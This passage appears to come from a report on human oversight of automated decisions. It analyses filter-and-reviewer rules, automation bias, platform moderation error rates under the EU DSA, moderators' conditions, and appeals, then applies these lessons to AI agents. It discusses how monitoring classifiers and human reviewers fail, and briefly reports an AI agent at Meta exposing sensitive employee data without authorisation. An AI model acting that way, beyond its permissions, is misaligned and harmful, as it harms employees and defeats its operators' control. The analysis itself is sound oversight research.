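| Both checks flag them | 81 | 100 |

Letting either check stop an action catches nine more violations but nearly doubles the false alarms. If both must flag the action, false alarms almost disappear, but nine more violations get through. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses the same two rules for a doctor and a diagnostic AI. It shows that, when judged by accuracy, requiring agreement can suit rare diseases and accepting either opinion can suit common ones. But if a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm, letting either check stop an action may be the better choice even when violations are rare.

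The two stages of auto mode's classifier follow the stricter rule, since both must flag an action before it is blocked. The same rule applies when a company asks reviewers to clear a filter's false alarms, because an action is stopped only if the filter flags it and the reviewer upholds the block.

Adding a human reviewer can make a system less safe if the reviewer can release what the filter stops. In the 1,053-tester experiment, testers and the classifier would together have stopped 943 commands if either could block one. If testers had been able to overrule any block, and had judged as they did in the experiment, only 137 would have been stopped. The real figure should be higher, because people would probably be more suspicious of a command if they knew a classifier had just blocked it.

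### How a reliable filter affects its reviewers

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that people work as carefully with a filter as without one. The mammography study by Taib and colleagues suggests otherwise. Readers found 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when using an AI that had missed them.

Suppose a filter misses 10% of violations and reviewers who don't rely on it catch 71% of those misses, so 2.9% of all violations get past both. The company then replaces the filter with one that misses only 5%. If the reviewers come to trust the new filter and catch only 39% of its misses, just over 3% of violations get past both, and the system as a whole is no safer than before.

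Those catch rates come from mammography and may not hold for AI agents, but Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call a "dominance trap", in seven clinical case studies. When the AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians could become less likely to correct it. Even with some automation bias, people and the AI could still do better together than either did alone if they made different mistakes.

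## Content moderation: what automated enforcement catches and misses

Large social media platforms also combine rules, filters and human reviewers, and EU law now requires them to publish error rates. Moderation differs from controlling an AI agent because people write most posts and platforms usually act only after a post is online, but violations are rare in both cases.

### From a post to a decision

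When a user uploads a video, the platform's automated systems apply its written policy on what people may post (called the Community Standards on Facebook and Instagram) by matching or by prediction. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) takes this distinction from earlier research.

Matching compares a video with material the platform has already judged. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file and looks it up in a list of codes for known material. Platforms rely mainly on this method to find terrorist and copyrighted content. It works like a deny-list, so it can't recognise material that isn't on the list. It rarely flags anything by mistake unless the list contains an error.

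The platform uses a learned filter, called a classifier, to predict whether a new video breaks a rule. YouTube says machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed, even before anyone has viewed it. The platform typically removes videos with high scores, sends uncertain ones to human reviewers and leaves the rest online. Hateful or toxic posts are more likely to need human review, because the same words can be an insult or a quotation. A video that passes every check may still reach a reviewer if a user reports it.

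When a platform removes or restricts a post in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement names the rule or law behind the decision and discloses any use of automation. Platforms also submit these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. But the database contains neither the post nor a link to it, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was right. It also doesn't cover violations that the platform missed, because platforms write statements only when they take action.

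### How much of the work is automated

Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements about moderation decisions that eight platforms submitted between late September 2023 and late January 2024. They found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of these decisions automatically. TikTok submitted 235 million of the statements, or 54%, so the result largely reflects TikTok's practices.

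Decisions were slower when people made them. In France, where TikTok relied more on manual detection and review, the median delay before it acted was more than 30 days. Some of YouTube's median delays exceeded 100 days. Automation may not explain the whole difference, because people may get the harder cases. Papaevangelou and Votta argue that demands for faster removal push platforms to automate more, which increases the risk of ignoring context.

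TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and TikTok confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct. If both percentages apply to the whole total, software made about 105 million removals, of which about 2.5 million, or almost 14,000 a day, were wrong.

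The total can't be compared with the much lower figure of 27.8 million removals that TikTok (2025) reported for the first half of the year. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes that the new total includes comments for the first time.

TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, 91% of them by automation, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the fourth quarter it removed 175.3 million, 87% of them by automation, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. After further review, TikTok reinstated between 4% and 5% of the removed videos in each quarter. That is about twice the 2.4% error rate it gave for automated decisions in the EU, although the two figures cover different regions and types of content. The true share of wrongful removals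 is probably higher than the share reinstated, since TikTok can reinstate only the videos it looks at again.

### What eight platforms reported for late 2025

The DSA also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms published the first reports in a common format in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025:

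| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |

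Several of these platforms, including YouTube and X, published newer reports in August 2026.

Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 appears to contradict its recall of 0.52, which means that its systems missed almost half of all violations. But both can be true if violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every 1,000,000 posts break the rules (an invented figure). With Facebook's precision and recall, the result would be:

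| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating posts | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable posts | 22 | 998,978 | 999,000 |

The system makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00.

YouTube's figures for user content are a more extreme case of the same arithmetic. They are consistent if about 1.1% of the items are violations. Out of a million items, YouTube's systems would then correctly remove about 16, wrongly remove two or three and miss nearly 10,800. Accuracy would still be 98.92%, because almost 99% of the items would be acceptable and the systems would leave nearly all of those alone.

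YouTube's recall figure of 0.0015 would mean that its automation misses about 998 violations in 1,000, which is hard to believe. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If only a tenth of those were correct automated removals, that recall would imply about 2 billion violating items in six months, or four for every monthly user in the EU. The figure more likely measures something narrower. For example, YouTube might count a violation as missed if software flagged it but a person made the final decision. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain how the platforms calculated recall.

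### The same word for different measurements

The three scores also reveal roughly what share of the tested items were violations. With *b* for that share, *R* for recall and *P* for precision:

1 − accuracy = *b*[(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

The left side is the share of all decisions that were wrong. On the right, *b*(1 − *R*) is the share that were missed violations, and *bR*(1 − *P*)/*P* is the share that were wrongful removals. Solving for *b* gives very different results, some of them rough because the platforms rounded their scores:

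| Share of tested items that were violations | Platform |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube (user content) |
| About 7% | LinkedIn |
| About 59% | YouTube (advertisements) |
| About 75% | Pinterest, X |
| About 96% | TikTok |
| No possible value | Snapchat |

A 96% violation rate is implausible for ordinary TikTok posts, so TikTok probably tested its systems on content it had already found and acted on. Its recall of 0.938 also matches the 93.8% of violating content that it acted on without human review. If TikTok reported that share as recall, the figure leaves out every violation it never found.

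Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy scores can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no decisions. The precision and recall would allow at most about 11% of decisions to be wrong, but the accuracy implies that 16% were. The scores may be averages across countries or come from different samples.

The table therefore can't be used to rank the platforms. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may come from a much harder test than TikTok's 0.938, and a platform that samples all its content will look worse than one that samples only what it has caught.

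Measuring recall is harder and takes a lot of labelling. If one post in 1,000 is a violation, reviewers have to label about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations, and even then a measured recall of 52% could be off by ten percentage points either way. Reviewers will also overlook some violations, which makes recall look better than it is.

An overall score can also hide poor results in particular languages. Under the EU's template, platforms should report separate figures for all 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven languages, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of its content. A national average could look good even if the filter hardly works in a minority language.

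### Meta's precision and prevalence

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), worldwide precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About one removal in 11 on Facebook was therefore a mistake.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company makes this estimate. People label a sample of the content Meta has acted on as violating or not. Two people may check the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. The sample covers most but not all enforcement actions. The labellers apply Meta's own rules, so the result is a useful measure of how often Meta agrees with its earlier decisions, but not an outside check.

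The sample contains nothing that Meta left online, so precision doesn't measure missed violations. Suppose Meta removes 1,000,000 posts and 910,000 of them are violations. Precision is 91% however many violations Meta missed, but recall would be 90% if it missed 100,000 and 8% if it missed ten million.

Some other statistics can be mistaken for catch rates. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it doesn't account for the ones Meta never found.

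Even a correct error rate can mislead if the denominator is large enough. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that these mistakes amounted to less than one in 1,000 of all posts produced. People produced hundreds of billions of posts that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals.

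Prevalence tells more about what Meta misses. It is the estimated share of content views that are of violating content, and Meta bases it on samples that reviewers label. Meta says that prevalence stayed consistent in most policy areas in the first half of 2026. It reported these changes:

| Policy area | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
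| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

A prevalence of 0.20% means that one view in 500 is of violating content. Because prevalence counts views, a violating video that a million people watch before Meta removes it counts a million times, and one that nobody watches doesn't count. Prevalence is therefore a reasonable measure of how much violating content users see, but it gives a threat seen only by its target the weight of a single view, however serious the threat.

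We can't calculate recall from prevalence alone, because prevalence depends on how much violating material people post as well as on how much Meta catches. If people post twice as many violent videos and Meta catches the same proportion just as quickly, prevalence doubles. Meta attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events. That is plausible, but we can't tell from prevalence alone whether Meta's filters also got worse.

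Prevalence estimates also depend on how reviewers label content. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of nudity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to improvements in its reviewers' training and procedures. Users may have been seeing the same amount of nudity as before.

A similar problem affects the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026, which Meta attributes to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. In March 2026, Meta said its next reports would also reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall may come from the change in measurement. If similar models remove the content and label the samples, they may miss the same posts, and measured prevalence would fall without any improvement for users. Meta could rule this out by having people label a share of the same samples.

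### One bug, many mistakes

In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms for what the company calls a very brief period. Meta's announcement doesn't give the cause, the duration or the number of posts affected.

Suppose Meta normally makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 removals. If the bug doubles the mistakes and correct removals stay the same, Meta makes 200 mistakes in 1,100 removals, and precision falls from 90% to 82%. If engineers fix the bug after three days, precision for the quarter is still 89.7%. A quarterly average can therefore look normal even though thousands or millions of people lost posts within a few days.

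A faulty classifier can make the same mistake across the platform at once, while a moderator who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes only in her own queue. One wrong entry in a list of known banned material can cause software to remove every copy of an innocent video. When software carries out most removals without human review, no reviewer has a chance to notice the pattern before the posts disappear.

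Wrongful removals produce complaints because the people affected know about them and can appeal. A bug that doubled the number of missed violations would be harder to detect, because few users would know that a post should have been removed. The company would have to find the problem through user reports or by checking samples of posts itself.

### Conflicts between the reports and the EU database

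Platforms describe the same decisions both in their own reports and in the statements they submit to the EU database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions in the second half of 2025:

| Platform | EU database | Platform's own report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
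| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported roughly as many moderation actions as they submitted to the database, but YouTube reported about 175 times as many. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or processes produce the two sets of figures. They suggest the same explanation for X, which had the worst database records of the eight platforms but one of the best reports.

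The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single statement in the database as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its statements as manual detection followed by a partly automated decision, but its own report describes very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual but supposedly made them on the day users created the posts, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

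These conflicts weaken any estimate of how much moderation is automated, including the one based on 439 million statements. Papaevangelou and Votta themselves regard X's data as unreliable. The conclusion that platforms automate most decisions is probably still right, because their own reports often describe more automation than the database does. An exact percentage would mean little, especially when one platform counts a partly automated decision as automated and another doesn't.

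Definitions also change within one company. TikTok (2025) reported that its automated moderation was 99.1% accurate in the second half of 2024, but a year later it reported 91.8% in the common EU format. Its systems may have become worse, but a new definition could also explain the drop. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) called the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of how well its automation worked. If a platform makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 removals and only ten of the affected users appeal successfully, counting successful appeals gives an error rate of 1% instead of 10%. Users who do appeal often succeed. Agence Europe reports that platforms overturned 30% of 165 million contested decisions in two years.

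Almost all these figures come from the platforms themselves. The DSA requires independent audits at least once a year, and approved researchers can apply for access to internal data. To verify recall, auditors or researchers would need a random sample of the posts a platform left up, as well as records of the posts it removed.

### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In January 2025, Meta announced changes that it said would allow more speech. It relaxed some of its written rules and focused its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. It also raised the confidence threshold its systems had to meet before removing content. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch less of the harmful content but would also remove fewer innocent people's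 posts.

Requiring more confidence means raising a classifier's threshold. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations, and Meta can choose between two settings (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations left up | Acceptable posts removed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower | 800 | 200 | 200 | 80% |
| Higher | 600 | 400 | 60 | 91% |

The higher threshold prevents 140 wrongful removals but leaves 200 more violations online. It is the better choice if a wrongful removal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a violation that stays up. That may well be true for a mild insult, but it is hard to argue for a post recruiting for a terrorist group. Meta's decision to treat severe and minor violations differently therefore makes sense. Deciding where to draw the line is harder, because one error harms the author of a post and the other harms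 the people it targets.

Meta considers the change a success. It said that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell in the first half of 2025 and continued to fall in the third quarter, while the prevalence of violating content stayed consistent across most problem areas. Critics feared that people would see more abuse. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily. It asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

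The published data can't settle this disagreement. Meta first published worldwide precision for the third quarter of 2025, months after the change, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. In the same quarter, the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, and the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. Meta attributes these increases largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. If that is correct, earlier and later prevalence figures aren't comparable in the areas where critics would look for harm.

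Relaxing the rules can also lower prevalence, because posts that no longer break a rule no longer count towards it. If Meta now permits an insult it used to ban, prevalence falls even if users see that insult as often as before. To compare the two periods fairly, Meta would have to sample views from before and after January 2025 and have the same reviewers label all of them under one version of the rules.

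## Content moderation: human moderators and appeals

Platforms mostly rely on people to label the samples behind their published error rates and to decide cases that software can't settle. Meta has depended for years on tens of thousands of contract workers in countries including India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). These workers' conditions affect how well they can do their work.

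### A moderator's shift

The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes research led by Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student who interviewed moderators in India. The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so moderators often had to judge the context of a remark made on another continent.

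A moderator in Colombia described an even faster pace of 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes him from research by Equidem, a labour rights group that interviewed 113 workers in four countries for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). His figures don't account for a full shift, since even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only three hours and 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, or the time limit may have applied only to some cases. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites earlier research in which a typical decision took roughly 10 to 30 seconds.

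In those seconds, the moderator also has to apply the platform's internal guidelines. Chatterjee calls them extensive, but platforms often treat them as trade secrets, so outsiders can't check their length. They can change often. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, a moderator in Colombia complains that the quality standard changes every month.

Using screen sharing, Chatterjee watched moderators choose the items they could finish quickly and leave the complex ones for later. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also let automated tools delete flagged words because that was faster than judging the post themselves. A moderator who knows the tool is unreliable might still do this to meet her quota, so training her to distrust it wouldn't help much, even though the behaviour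 looks like automation bias.

Pay can add to the pressure. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, surveyed 206 moderators in 2025 and interviewed more than 40 workers. Many said productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay. One worker in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled within a year and that moderators watched videos at two or three times normal speed to keep up. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, a worker says that disagreeing with automated quality scores could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. If the software that grades a reviewer makes the same mistakes as the software she is checking, she could lose money by correcting them.

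These accounts come from campaigning organisations and from workers who chose to speak to them. They are good evidence that such conditions exist, but not of how common they are. Contracts provide firmer evidence about individual employers. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) examines documents that four workers obtained under data protection law. Contracts from the outsourcing company Teleperformance set a working week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed the employer to require more. One worker said the employer had described the job as translation.

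The 19 American moderators in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) worked in very different conditions. They worked 38 hours a week on average, more than half earned at least $90,000 a year, and 42% worked directly for a large technology company. A comparison between AI and "human moderators" therefore means little unless it specifies which moderators they were and how much time they had.

### Effects on mental health

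Those 19 Americans averaged 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of them dealt with material showing child abuse. In the best recent survey of distress, Spence and DeMarco received answers from 160 of roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored at a level associated with clinical depression. In an earlier anonymous survey, open to anyone with the link, the figures were 35% and 48%.

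The lower figures are probably more reliable for the company concerned, because an 80% response rate leaves less room for the most distressed people to be over-represented. But the moderators in the newer survey were also younger and had been in the job for an average of 21 months, compared with 52 in the earlier one.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. The content may have caused the difference, but moderators were surveyed only once and judged for themselves what was distressing, so those who were already unwell may have reported seeing more of it. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their wellbeing.

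None of these figures measures how distress affects accuracy, but moderators' accounts suggest two possible effects. A moderator in Türkiye told UNI Global Union that after enough violent videos he and his colleagues stopped reacting to anything, which could make it harder to notice when a post is unusually serious. Others said they turned off the software that blurs disturbing images because it hid details they needed to label the images correctly, which lowered their performance scores.

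### How far moderators agree

People apply the same rule differently even when they have plenty of time and no quota. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, using posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. They collected 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. Two of the researchers then independently labelled every post using Bluesky's definition: "Rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose."

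Bluesky and the two researchers, compared in pairs, agreed on 83% to 92% of the posts. Seven language models were 84% to 91% accurate on the same task, which is within the range of agreement between people.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two people each called 40% of the posts rude at random, they would still agree on 52% of them (0.4² + 0.6²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

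κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 52%, the observed agreement of 83% to 92% gives a kappa of about 0.65 to 0.83, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements are probably concentrated in a small part of the sample, because most random posts are plainly not rude. If they were all about posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, two people who agreed on 83% of the whole sample would have disagreed on about 43% of those posts.

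The study was limited to English text posts, and two of the three human judges were researchers rather than working moderators. Chou and colleagues inferred that people had made Bluesky's decisions, mainly because more than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post. They also counted a post as rude if the company hosting a model refused to process it, which happened with 136 posts in GPT-5's test. The models' scores therefore partly measure the hosting company's filter.

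Disagreement between people limits how accurate any filter can be. When two people disagree about whether a post is rude, a filter's yes-or-no label must differ from one person's judgment. If they disagree on 17% of posts, the filter's error rates measured against each person must add up to at least 17%, so at least one of those rates is 8.5% or higher, however good the model is.

A company that claims to enforce such a rule exactly must therefore mean that its system matches one interpretation of it. The company can appoint someone to make the final decision, as Meta does when a third person settles disputes between two labellers. The measured error rate then depends partly on who that person is. Careful people may disagree about some of the 9% of Facebook removals that Meta's labellers considered mistakes.

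A company can also write a more detailed rule. Two moderators are more likely to agree on whether a post contains one of 200 listed insults than on whether it is rude. But like any fixed rule, the list would flag some harmless posts and miss new insults. It would also add pages to guidelines that a moderator already has only seconds to apply.

Agreement also depends on the type of violation. Among posts that the human judges labelled unanimously, every model recognised at least 95% of the rude ones. Most models missed a considerably larger share of threats and intolerance, although they almost never flagged harmless posts for either. A model that detects rudeness well may therefore still miss threats.

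### Comparing people with AI

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Moderators* that professional reviewers outperformed all six AI models tested. The task was brand safety, or keeping advertisements away from videos that an advertiser considers unsuitable. The reviewers and models checked 1,500 videos for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, for death, injury and war, or for children's content. The reviewers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best models.

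Most of that difference came from false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the unsuitable videos and the reviewers caught 97%, but its precision was 84% and theirs was 98%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable videos, while the reviewers flagged about 2%. All the models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer". Human review cost $974, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $56 and a smaller version with the same F1 score cost $28.

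The comparison probably favours the reviewers somewhat, because their labels served as the correct answers for the models. A senior colleague measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their work. If a reviewer made a mistake that the colleague didn't check, the study would count a model's correct answer as wrong. In one case the colleague corrected, all six models had classified a clip about a fictional serial killer as violent content and the reviewer hadn't.

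In March 2026, Meta reported almost the opposite result in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. Meta said that in early tests, an AI system caught more than twice as much violating sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By November, Meta was claiming much less for its systems as a whole. It said they made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

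| | Levi and colleagues, 2025 | Meta, March 2026 | Meta, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | Employees of Zefr, a brand-safety company | Meta | Meta |
| Material | 1,500 videos in three categories | Adult sexual solicitation | An average over violating content |
| People in the comparison | Professional reviewers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Result | People more accurate than all six models | AI caught over twice as much, with over 60% fewer mistakes | AI found 10% more, with 13% fewer mistakes |
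| Published evidence | Dataset, method and scores | Result only | Result only |

Meta's March claim that its AI system caught twice as many violations as human reviewers could mean two things. If both checked the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, because they caught only half as many as the system did. If the system checked more posts, it could have caught twice as many violations without being any better at judging them. Meta hasn't published the number of posts, the time that reviewers had, or its definition of a mistake.

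Both companies' results could be correct, because they compared different models with different people on different tasks. Zefr's reviewers watched each video in full or for its first 60 seconds, so many had three or four times as long as the moderators in India. Zefr's study also used much older models than Meta was using in 2026. A company choosing between people and AI would need to test both on its own content, giving reviewers as much time as they would have at work.

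Meta employees have described the new systems much less favourably, telling *The Guardian* that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's report that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees gave no error rates, and they may have been unhappy about the job cuts.

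Their account and Meta's average could still both be accurate. Suppose 90% of mistakes used to occur in widely spoken languages and 10% in others. If the new systems cut mistakes in the first group by 20% and increased them in the second by 50%, total mistakes would fall by 13% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. But coverage only means that a system will produce a verdict in a language, so Meta would have to publish error rates for each language to show that the verdicts are good.

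Meta said that AI did half of its content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year, but only for certain content formats. That figure is a share of the workload, not of the staff as Hutchinson's headline suggests. Meta says people will still make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account.

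### What appeals show

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU appealed to platforms against 165 million moderation decisions, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents this as evidence that the law helps users, and the law probably does help them. The 30% covers only decisions that users appealed, so it can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

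Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 300 of them by mistake. Of the 300 people whose posts were wrongly removed, 60 appeal, as do 140 people whose posts did break the rules. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 60 of 200 decisions, or 30%, although its error rate is 3%. Now suppose that 1,000 of the removals were mistakes but the same numbers of people appealed. The reversal rate would still be 30%, but the error rate would be 10%.

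People who think they have a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But it could be lower if spammers appealed everything and most ordinary users didn't bother. The platforms also decide these appeals themselves, so they may repeat their original mistakes. The nearly 50 million reversals give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, if most of them were justified.

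Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers the year to March 2026, when this body received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit. It overturned 59% of the decisions for which it could review the content:

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
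| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content for review. The Centre rightly reports these cases separately, since they don't show whether the platform's decision was wrong. Including them would raise the overturn rate to 88%. Most of them concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the evidence in fewer than 150.

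The 59% overturn rate depends heavily on who submits disputes. Campaign groups submitted many posts they considered hateful, and three groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. About half of all reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of those cases and in 48% of the rest.

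The way cases are selected also makes it unsafe to rank the platforms. Davies reported in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* that TikTok "fared worst" on hate speech, because the Centre overturned 83% of its decisions to leave posts up, compared with 58% of YouTube's. That could mean that TikTok enforces its rules less well, or that campaigners sent in more clear-cut cases from TikTok. People also disagree about borderline posts, so some of the overturned decisions may have been reasonable.

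Even a selective set of disputes can reveal specific failures. A non-profit organisation submitted hundreds of racist Instagram comments about a football match, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them and found that all broke Meta's rules. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, mostly in Slovak, that filters had missed or platforms had never assessed, and the Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed. These cases don't measure how much hate speech Slovak users see, but they show platforms where to look for a problem.

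Finding a mistake doesn't always lead to a correction. The Centre's decisions aren't binding and took 65 days on average. The Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

### What carries over to AI agents

Several of these problems would also affect people who oversee AI agents. Two managers may disagree about whether "clean up old branches" permits an agent to delete branches on a shared server, just as two moderators disagree about rudeness. A reviewer with a quota has an incentive to choose the quicker option, so if approving an action takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation, she is likely to approve more than she should. An investigator without a record of what the agent did has the same problem as the Appeals Centre has with suspended accounts.

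Complaints would also be a poor measure of an agent's errors, because they would again reveal unnecessary blocks far more often than missed violations.

Other lessons don't transfer, because moderation mostly happens after publication. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake or take down one it missed. This doesn't undo all the harm, since people may already have read a threat, and a post about an election is of little use if it returns 65 days later. But many mistakes are small enough that platforms can tolerate a steady rate of them. Meta runs Facebook even though about one removal in 11 is wrong. A bank couldn't accept a similar error rate from an agent that makes large payments, because it might never recover the money.

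A company that runs an AI agent has more control over it than a platform has over its users. Facebook has to accept posts on almost any subject from billions of people, and someone who loses an account can often open another. The company can give its agent only the tools it needs for a narrow task, require approval for certain actions and switch it off while someone investigates a problem. It can also tolerate more false alarms when checking irreversible actions, because wrongly blocking an agent usually just delays some work, whereas wrongly removing a post silences a person.

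The ability to switch off an AI agent is useful only if the operator uses it in time. In March 2026, Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* cited a report that an AI agent at Meta had exposed sensitive employee data without authorisation. Switching off such an agent after a leak can only prevent further leaks.

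## What effective oversight requires in practice

A stop button prevents harm only if the person beside it notices the problem, is alert enough to react and wants to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts), self-control and fitting intentions.

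### Four conditions and one clerk

Suppose an AI system in a benefits office reads applications and proposes to award or refuse each one, and a clerk must approve each proposal before a letter goes out. One applicant is a fruit picker who earned well in August and has earned nothing since. The system treats his August wage as his regular monthly income and proposes a refusal.

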